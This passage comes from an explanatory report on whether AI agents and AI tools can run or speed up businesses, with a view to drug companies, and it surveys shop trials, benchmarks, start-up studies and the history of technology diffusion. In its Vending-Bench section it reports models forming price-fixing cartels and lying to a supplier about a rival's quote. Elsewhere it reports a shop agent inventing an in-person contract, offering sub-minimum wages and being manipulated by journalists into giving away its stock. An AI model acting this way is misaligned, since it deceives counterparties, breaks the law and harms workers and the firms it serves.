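Amodei hopes that AI will build cell models, animal models or simulations good enough that drugs need fewer rounds of human trials. Teslo replies that today's AI systems learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which predict human responses poorly, and that better systems will need much more data from people. Most of that data comes from small early trials, so AI systems can improve only as fast as those trials produce results.

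## Can an AI agent run a business by itself?

After a regulator approves a product, a company still has to make it, price it and find customers. AI agents have tried this kind of work, but with snacks, candles and coffee rather than medicines. People still did the physical and legal work, so the trials test the weaker version of the claim, in which AI only makes the decisions.

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, took part in the three best-documented trials:

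| | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Anthropic and Google models at first, Claude Opus 4.8 by August |
| Length | About a month in 2025 | Several months, to December 2025 | From 1 April 2026, with a three-year lease |
| Starting money | Not stated by Anthropic | Not stated by Anthropic | $100,000 |
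| What the agent could do | Choose stock, set prices, message customers, place orders | The same, plus browse shops online and create payment links | Buy stock with a company card, set prices and opening hours, hire staff |
| What people did | Restocked the shop and played the wholesaler | Restocked, approved every purchase, stopped bad deals | Served customers, helped with permits, carried out a dismissal |
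| Result | Loss | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Down $62,000 after four months |

### Project Vend

The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent's emails went only to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler, so the agent never had to deal with a real supplier.

Claude was good at finding unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones, but its commercial decisions were poor. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude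 announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Overnight on 31 March it claimed to have signed a contract in person, and the next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods. Anthropic does not know why this happened.

Anthropic blames many of the errors on a lack of business tools and on training that makes Claude too willing to agree to requests. Its *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, a customer database and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claude to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic.

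Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which only made custom merchandise, did better.

Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end, though Anthropic does not give a total profit. Better models and tools helped, but the staff had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. People still had to step in to stop the agents from making bad deals. The two agents were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, a contract US law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper agent also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage.

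Less friendly customers did more damage. Futurism reports that the agent at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the journalists talked it into giving away its entire stock. Later agents may be harder to fool. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) describes a newer one, Vendo, that resisted editors' tricks.

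All of these businesses were tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported total sales of just over $14,000 across seven machines, an average of about $2,000 each.

### A simulated year of trading

Testing agents in real shops is slow, so Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending machine business. Under the current rules, which *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* summarises, the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. A program calculates sales from the price, day, season and weather. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, and some deliveries arrive late. One simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, more than the model can process at once, so it has to rely on notes and reminders.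 The score is the final bank balance, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives as an average over five runs.

In a simulation reported in August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If it too started with $500, it earned about $29 a day.

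The score does not depend on how the agent earned the money. In the August round, the models began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted less. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, so a real firm could not keep the profits from it once the authorities found out.

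Newer models do not always score higher, either. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 but behaved better, according to Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Honesty may cost money in the simulation, but Fable 5 behaved badly and still underperformed, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*.

### A real shop and a café

For Andon Market, the company rented a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and told an agent called Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Andon Market published in Luna's name, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Luna consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

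About two weeks after the opening, visitors found boxes of a knockoff board game, several copies of a book about mushrooms, many candles and no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, said that Luna could do each task individually but that "a strategic element" might be missing (RetailOwner's *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*).

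Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports the $62,000 loss. If the store's account pays the rent, four months of it accounts for $30,000, about half the loss. At the same rate, the remaining $38,000 would last another two and a half months, though some of the early spending presumably went to setup. Rent for the full three-year lease is $270,000, so the store cannot last that long on its starting money. A reporter from the news site SFGate who visited in September saw no customers.

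Luna's individual mistakes are better evidence of its ability than the shop's loss, because many new shops lose money in their first months and no human manager ran a comparable shop alongside it. Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". It also posted an employee's salary where the other staff could read it. Kaia Rivera, who works there, told *The New York Times*, "You can’t have an AI boss with no humans."

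The dismissal is the most informative case. Luna had written an attendance policy, then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, but Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness* puts the number of late shifts at around 23. Luna gave the employee warnings and extra training for months, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Lukas Petersson, the other founder, sees this as a persistent weakness of agents, which often fail to act unless prompted.

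Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over the operations of a Stockholm café. Distill Intelligence puts sales at 44,000 kronor before subtracting rent, wages and ingredients. The café may therefore have lost money, although the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) suggests a success.

### Polsia

Polsia charges customers a monthly fee for AI agents that set up and run an online company for them, writing the software, sending emails and posting advertisements. The agents have roles such as chief executive and engineer and work in daily cycles, according to AI Productivity's *Polsia Claims $3.5M Run Rate With One Founder, Zero Employees, All AI*. The article called the revenue claims unverified. Ben Cera, the founder, later claimed a run rate of $10 million.

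A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, and it can overstate the year's revenue when customers leave quickly. In The Next New Thing's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, Cera said that about 50% of customers cancel in the first month and that some of the revenue comes from one-off purchases such as domain names. Suppose 1,000 people sign up at $50 a month. The company takes in $50,000 in the first month, a run rate of $600,000. If half of them then cancel and the rest stay, it takes in $325,000 over the year.

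| Question | What Polsia or its founder claims | What critics claim |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | More than 120,000 companies built | 7,437 of 118,683 active, or 6.3% |
| Revenue | Approaching $10 million a year | Little or none of it is sure to recur for a year |
| Autonomy | Agents run the companies | People grade the agents' work and can override them |

The critics' figures come from *Polsia raised $30M; source map*, an online post that cites a May 2026 snapshot of Polsia's own data. Nobody appears to have confirmed them independently. Still, it is fair to ask how so few active companies could bring in $10 million a year. At $29 a month, the lowest price AI Productivity gives, that would take about 29,000 subscriptions, roughly four for each company the critics count as active. Owners of idle companies may still be paying, or customers may be buying a lot besides the subscription.

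The $10 million, even if confirmed, would be Polsia's own income, and most of it would probably be fees from people who hope to have a business. The test of whether the agents can run companies is what those companies earn from their customers. Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* reports that Polsia also takes 20% of that revenue. Polsia could answer the question by publishing how much this share brings in and how many of its companies are still in business after a year. Polsia itself has a human founder who raises money and answers critics.

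### Paid projects

A firm also has to produce work that customers will accept. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product drawings, websites, animations and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

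Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best rate rose from 2.5% (6 projects) in October 2025 to 16.1% (about 39 projects) in July 2026. According to Scale AI, the median project takes a professional around 11.5 hours. METR's time horizon for the best models is longer than that, so task length is not the only obstacle. METR's tasks are mostly software, while many of these projects require skill in judging images or sound.

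The index may be too harsh a test of a laboratory company, which seldom needs animation. A real client would also ask for corrections, which would fix some of the failed projects. But every project comes with a clear brief, whereas a founder has to decide what to make. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

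### Twenty steps in a row

An agent can be reliable at each task and still fail at a project that needs all of them. Suppose a product launch has 20 necessary steps, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To reach 90%, the agent would need about 99.5% reliability at each step.

Checking helps a lot if the checker is good. In the table below, the agent retries once whenever a checker finds an error, and the retry also succeeds 95% of the time.

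| Errors the checker finds | Reliability per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 20% | 96% | 44% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

A second copy of the same model tends to miss the mistakes the first copy missed, a problem Project Vend's chief executive had. A checker of this kind may therefore belong near the top of the table. When a checker does catch a mistake, the agent may repeat it on the second attempt. If second attempts work half the time, even a perfect checker raises the chance of success only to 60%.

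Many business decisions are less fragile than this. A shop can survive a bad order of candles, and most of the steps in running it are not strictly necessary. Other decisions can't be retried. A company that signs the wrong three-year lease usually has to keep paying for it. A checker that reviews each action will also miss what an agent fails to do, such as enforcing its own attendance policy.

### What the law leaves to people

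Luna chose its staff, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. British and American law does not treat an AI system as a person, so an AI system cannot own property, including shares in a company. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. Directors may take advice from software, but they must exercise their own judgement.

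Agents have more freedom to make contracts. In most US states, software can conclude a contract without anybody reviewing it, but the contract binds the person or company using the software, so Andon Labs is responsible for a bad deal that Luna makes. Banks have to identify the people behind a company before they open an account, so an agent can spend only from an account that people have opened. If an agent underpays a worker or sells a dangerous product, the injured party can sue the company, and sometimes its directors, but can't collect from the agent, which has no money of its own.

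These rules prevent an AI agent from running a business with no people involved, but they hardly slow a small shop. One director could approve an agent's candle orders in minutes, though approving the plan for a $50 million clinical trial would take much longer.

### From a shop to a laboratory company

A shop buys finished goods that people already know how to use. It learns within days whether they sell, and most of its mistakes cost little. A company founded on a scientific result may have nothing to sell for years. It has to choose which product to develop, secure patents, persuade investors to wait and get through trials. One decision, such as which disease to treat first, can use up most of the money before anyone knows whether it was right.

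Success in running a shop would be weak evidence that an agent could found a drug company, and failure would be weak evidence that it couldn't. Retail also depends on taste, location and passing trade, which matter little in drug development, so an agent that fails in a shop might be better at reading trial data than at choosing stock.

Some of the weaknesses would carry over, however. An agent that gives discounts to anyone who asks might also give away too much when it licenses a patent. Forgetting a plan would probably do more harm in a laboratory company than in a shop, because the plan has to last longer. CRISPR Therapeutics got its first medicine approved ten years after its founding, while Luna lost track of its attendance policy within months. Better memory tools may fix that, but a trial of a few months cannot show whether an agent would keep to a ten-year plan.

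## Do founders who use AI build companies faster?

Most founders who use AI keep making the decisions and hand over part of the work, such as writing software, drafting advertisements or answering customers. A person still owns the company, signs its lease and may notice when the AI has forgotten something. This arrangement is easier to study than a shop run by an AI agent, because researchers can give AI to hundreds of founders chosen at random and compare their businesses with those of founders who didn't receive it.

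### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for one year. Most made between about $15 and $340 a month.

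The researchers randomly assigned the owners to two groups. One group could send unlimited questions over WhatsApp to an adviser based on GPT-4, which answered each with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers had given it information about local conditions, so it would suggest a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital. The other group received business guides. Owners seldom use such guides, and only one of the 640 later mentioned them, so the study comes close to comparing an AI adviser with no help.

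The owners answered four surveys over the next two months, and the researchers combined their revenue and profit into a single score. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on this score. One estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16, which is consistent with a modest benefit or a slight harm.

The researchers had also planned to compare stronger and weaker businesses. The final version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

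Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to Otis and colleagues, the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. The weaker owners tended to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices or advertising more. The stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a detergent that car-wash customers wanted.

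Generic advice, such as to cut prices, can lose a business money. If a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and cuts its price from 100 to 90, her profit on each sale halves, and she has to sell twice as many to make the same profit.

This explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers looked for it in the messages and surveys after the fact. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A newer one would probably give better advice and could carry out some of it, but the owner would still have to choose which advice to follow.

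Practice with AI might improve that judgement. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with a tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for students who did not. The study had only 52 students, 16 of them in the comparison group, and the difference was barely statistically significant. It also did not test whether customers would buy from the businesses in the plans.

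### Knowing where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a much better result from a more recent experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to pay for it, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

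The start-ups that studied those examples found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy, and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also wanted 39.5% less outside capital, while their demand for staff did not change.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can help founders build companies faster. But both groups had AI, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use it and doesn't show how either group would have done without it. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) describes what is probably the same experiment. In that description, the experiment varied encouragement as well as knowledge, so some founders may have responded only to the encouragement.

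The typical start-up's gain is also unclear, because the increases in revenue were largest among the top 10%. Suppose nine firms earn $10,000 each and a tenth earns $100,000. If only the tenth firm's revenue rises, to $271,000, the total grows from $190,000 to $361,000, which is 1.9 times as high. The real gains were probably more widely shared, since more firms won customers.

The programme lasted ten weeks. One start-up built a system that classifies tenders, checks that they meet the rules and prices bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers. When revenue is this small, a single contract can double it, so it would be useful to know whether the difference between the two groups lasts for several years.

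### Staff, sales and new firms

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to study far more companies. It follows 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, which averaged 11 workers and about $700,000 in annual revenue. It estimates the share of each firm's work that generative AI could do, based on the firm's mix of jobs just before the release, and compares firms with high and low shares.

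A start-up whose tasks were all exposed to AI in this sense cut its staff by 8%, mostly junior employees and people who carried out plans rather than made them. On average, 31% of a start-up's tasks were exposed. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the average start-up lost about 2.5% of its staff, or roughly a quarter of one job.

More exposed firms were also 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales and 21% more likely to receive venture capital. They were of similar age to the other firms, so their higher sales suggest faster growth, but these figures do not measure how many months sooner a firm reached its first million dollars. The researchers found sales data for only 45% of the start-ups, and they measured what AI could do for a firm rather than how much the firm used it. However, their results on staff held up when they excluded technology companies, or firms in California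 and New York.

Founders also started 6% more companies in the more exposed markets, but the average start-up was 4% smaller, so total employment barely changed. Investors who had focused on those markets made 7% more investments, but their initial investments were about 12% smaller.

A high number of US business applications today is weak evidence that AI has led more people to found companies, partly because many applicants never hire anyone. Applications had also risen before ChatGPT was released, from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, according to the Census Bureau.

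Firms built around AI seem to be smaller. Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm* summarises a June 2026 paper by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, who found that venture-backed companies of this kind had 25% fewer employees and flatter structures. AI may have reduced their need for staff, or they may be in businesses that needed fewer people anyway.

### Medvi's two employees

In April 2026 *The New York Times* profiled Medvi, which sells GLP-1 weight-loss drugs online and seemed to have almost fulfilled Altman's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company. Matthew Gallagher started it with $20,000 and a set of AI tools, and his only hire was his brother Elliot. Medvi had revenue of $401 million in 2025, its first full year, and ended that year with 250,000 customers, according to eWeek's *Man Turns $20K and AI Tools Into a $1.8B Telehealth Business*. The $1.8 billion in many headlines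 was its projected revenue for 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*.

PYMNTS compares Medvi with Hims & Hers, a competitor with $2.4 billion in revenue and 2,442 employees. That is about $1 million per employee, while Medvi's 2025 revenue comes to $200 million for each brother. But Medvi relies on other companies to prescribe, prepare and ship the drugs. Its reported net profit margin was 16.2%, so its costs were about $336 million. Much of that presumably paid for drugs and advertising. If even a fifth paid for labour at $100,000 a year, it would cover about 670 people outside Medvi's headcount.

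The work the brothers handled themselves was still remarkable, though AI did some of it badly. The customer service chatbot invented drug prices and products. When an update broke the checkout page, Gallagher had to run home from a hike to fix it.

Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* reports that Medvi's marketing used AI-generated pictures of patients and the name of a doctor who said he had nothing to do with the company. Social media accounts with fake doctors also promoted Medvi.

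The FDA had written to Medvi on 20 February 2026 about the website medvi.io. ABC Color's *Empresa de telemedicina factura millones, pero está en la mira de autoridades* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the FDA objected to claims that the products contained the same active ingredient as brands such as Wegovy and Ozempic. The FDA said these claims implied that it had approved or evaluated the products. It had not, because pharmacies mix these versions themselves. Gallagher replied that the site belonged to an outside marketing firm and that he had made the firm remove the material. Futurism confirms that the FDA sent many similar letters to other companies around that time.

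These disputes make it harder to tell how much of Medvi's speed came from AI, though they do not show that the revenue figures are wrong. Some of that speed may have come from advertising that a more cautious company would have avoided. Medvi also entered a market with enormous demand. About one American in eight now takes a drug of this type, according to ABC Color. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* also advises scepticism about the story.

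### Base44, and what "billion-dollar" means

Maor Shlomo launched Base44, whose software builds an app from a user's description, in early 2025 without outside investors. That June, the website builder Wix bought it for about $80 million, with further payments until 2029 if Base44 met certain targets. Base44 had eight employees by then, and Shlomo said it had made a profit of $189,000 in May. At that rate, Wix would have needed about 35 years to earn back its $80 million, so it was mostly paying for expected growth. Wix could speed up that growth by offering Base44 to its own customers, and later in 2025 it forecast that Base44's annualized revenue would reach about $50 million by the end of the year.

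The $80 million is a sale price, the amount a buyer pays for the whole company. Revenue is what customers pay in a given period, before costs. A valuation is usually based on what investors pay for a small part of a company. If they pay $10 million for 1%, the valuation is $1 billion, even if no buyer would pay that much for all of it.

In the technology industry, "billion-dollar company" normally refers to a company's valuation, but the figures for Medvi are revenue. If its revenue did reach $1.8 billion with the same margin, its profit would be about $290 million. A buyer willing to pay ten times annual profit would offer $2.9 billion, while one who feared new drug rules might pay only three times, or just under $900 million.

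Neither company is a good guide to what most founders can expect, because journalists write about the few that grow fastest. Suppose one founder in 100,000 builds a huge company within a year. If cheap AI tools raise the number of people who try from one million to three million, 30 huge companies will appear instead of 10, even though no founder's chances have improved. To measure whether AI improves those chances, researchers would need to count the failures too, which is hard when people abandon a business after a weekend. Many of Polsia's customers may have abandoned theirs, if its critics are right that few of the companies are active.

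### From more code to more customers

AI has probably helped start-ups most with programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year, measured by the number of completed pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The company did not limit use of its AI tools, so most other companies should expect smaller gains.

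Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of that increase may have had causes other than AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46. Two other methods gave factors of only about 1.14 and 1.18, but He et al. think those methods understate a benefit that grows with experience.

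Checking the code became the difficult part. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and people reviewed only 68% of them, down from 89%. AI reviewed most of the rest. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would not reveal every fault.

Founders may do better than this company because they have no old code to work around. Developers who adopted AI made 44% more changes in code projects started since 2022. In older projects they made about 12% more, an increase that could be due to chance.

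In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of the work, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

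| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In Jones's formula, that corresponds to θ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, a tighter bottleneck than the −1 he reports for the median research field. The researchers call their model highly stylised and fitted it only to the autocomplete results. Agents did better than the model predicted because they also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests.

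The developers were not a random sample, and people may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project. To test for this, the researchers looked at Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of about 23%. Busy new projects could therefore explain some of the increase seen with AI tools, but not most of it.

AI has a smaller effect on programmers as a whole than on those who use it. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,000 developers, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

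More finished software has not led to more use. About 100,000 new apps appeared on Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. Demirer and colleagues measured how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months and found no increase on Apple's store, Google Play or the Chrome Web Store. For Apple's store, they had to measure use by ratings instead of downloads, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

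The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have not found them. They also did not cover software that companies buy or write for their own use, where AI could be more valuable. A founder who sells scheduling software to 20 dental practices would not appear in their counts.

### What a faster product does not solve

If a founder needs six months to build a product and another twelve to win enough customers to sustain the company, building the product ten times as fast cuts the total from 18 months to 12.6, a speedup of about 1.4 times. To speed this up much more, the founder also has to find customers faster, which competitors with the same tools are trying to do too.

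App stores can show only a few products on the first page, and websites often auction their advertising space. If AI doubles the number of founders competing for that space, ad prices rise and each new customer costs more. A company that already has customers, like Wix, can avoid much of this expense. Founders therefore have a good reason to sell their company early to one like this, even when AI could help a small team run it for years.

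Earning buyers' trust also takes time. A hospital buying software usually wants to know whether the seller protects patients' data, who else uses the product and whether the company will still exist in five years. An AI can write convincing answers within minutes, but it can do so for dishonest sellers too, as the fake doctors in Medvi's advertisements suggest. Careful buyers will therefore rely more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as an audit or a long record with other hospitals.

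Capital has become less of an obstacle for software founders, judging by the lower demand for it in Kim, Kim and Koning's experiment and the smaller first investments after ChatGPT. AI does less to reduce the capital that founders of drug companies need. It may let them hire fewer programmers and office staff, but someone with a new osteoporosis drug would still have to raise the money for its long and expensive final trial.

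## How fast did earlier technologies spread, and does AI follow them?

How soon a new product matters depends on how quickly customers adopt it. Three years after its first approval, the gene therapy Casgevy had reached roughly one in eighty eligible patients, while OpenAI's ChatGPT grew to a reported 1.2 billion weekly users within about four years of its release in November 2022. There are precedents for both fast and slow adoption, but a precedent helps only if whatever caused the speed or delay also applies to AI, or to the products that AI might help people invent. AI and those products could spread at different speeds. For example, engineering firms could adopt AI within months and use it to design a heating system that takes twenty years to spread to households.

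### Two centuries of adoption lags

The broadest evidence comes from Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003, including railways, electricity, mobile phones and the internet. Their adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Good records of arrival dates are rare, so they infer the date from how use grew afterwards:

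1. They take a measure of use, such as the tonnage of motorised merchant ships.
2. In their model, use grows fastest just after arrival, when each new version of the technology adds a lot, and then slows in a predictable way.
3. They estimate the general shape of this curve from US data and apply it to every other country.
4. If a country's growth is still slowing sharply, the technology arrived recently. If the curve has nearly straightened out, it arrived long ago.

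How much a country uses a technology does not affect the arrival date, so a country with few ships can still be an early adopter. For steam and motor ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Measured from the first US steamboat patent in 1788, the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the published version (Comin and Hobijn 2010). Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950. At that rate, a 15-year lag would reach zero for a technology invented 35 years later, so the decline must eventually slow.

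These estimates are rough. The method dated a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention in nearly a third of cases, and Comin and Hobijn excluded those cases. They also did not try to explain why the lags shrank, so the trend alone is no reason to expect AI to continue it.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, distinguished between when a technology arrives in a country and how much the country eventually uses it. On a graph of use over time, a later arrival shifts the curve to the right and lighter use shifts it down. They found that the gap between rich and poor countries had been narrowing in arrival times but widening in use.

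Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization. The average lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones, but developing economies still used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies did. This gap has started to narrow for the newest technologies.

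AI seems to fit the pattern so far. Chatbots reached most countries almost at once, but 23.4% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 42.7% in the United States, according to World Bank figures cited by Orrell (2026) in *The Daily Scrape*. The gap is wider for advanced uses.

### What made penicillin and ChatGPT fast

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. In 1940, Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their Oxford colleagues showed that its extract, penicillin, could cure infected mice. Their first patient began to recover in February 1941, then died after the supply ran out. American government laboratories and drug companies found more productive strains and learned to grow the mould in deep tanks. US output rose over 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, and ordinary pharmacies began selling penicillin in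 March 1945.

Production was the main bottleneck, and the war made governments willing to pay almost anything to remove it. Companies knew the army would buy whatever they made. Doctors already gave injections, so hospitals hardly had to change how they worked, and doctors often saw patients improve within days. The COVID-19 vaccines had similar advantages. A new antibiotic designed with AI might spread just as fast in an emergency, but only a few products can have that kind of priority at once.

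ChatGPT spread quickly because it was free to try, worked on phones and computers that people already owned, and required nobody's permission to use. It relied on the internet, which companies and governments had spent decades building. Other AI software has the same advantage, but a new battery or alloy does not.

Even free software does not reach everyone quickly. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports 2025 figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, but only 14% of those aged 55 to 74 did, although 87% of the older group used the internet. The most common reason older people gave for not using generative AI, at 43%, was that they saw no need for it.

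### Why factories were slow to electrify

The best-known example of a technology spreading slowly is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David used in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took until the 1920s to reach 50%, as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts.

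In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked several floors around the engine to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the belts could reach them. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the rest. They gained little, because the shafts, belts and floors still determined how work moved through the building.

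The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor (unit drive). *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so companies could build lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole shift to between 1880 and 1930. He concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same equipment and labour. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the jump in US manufacturing productivity after the First World War to these new factories.

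David blamed much of the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". An owner whose factory was still sound had good reason to wait until it wore out.

This cause applies only partly to AI. A company's equivalent of the old factory is its software, contracts, job descriptions and approval steps, and most of these cost far less to replace than a building. But engineers also had to discover the better factory layout, and companies adopting AI face a similar problem. A company that uses a chatbot to write the same report for the same weekly meeting has kept its old way of working, like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts.

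### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work costs money before it brings any in. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that official statistics make this period look worse than it is, because they count the staff time spent on new processes and training but mostly leave out the value of what that work creates.

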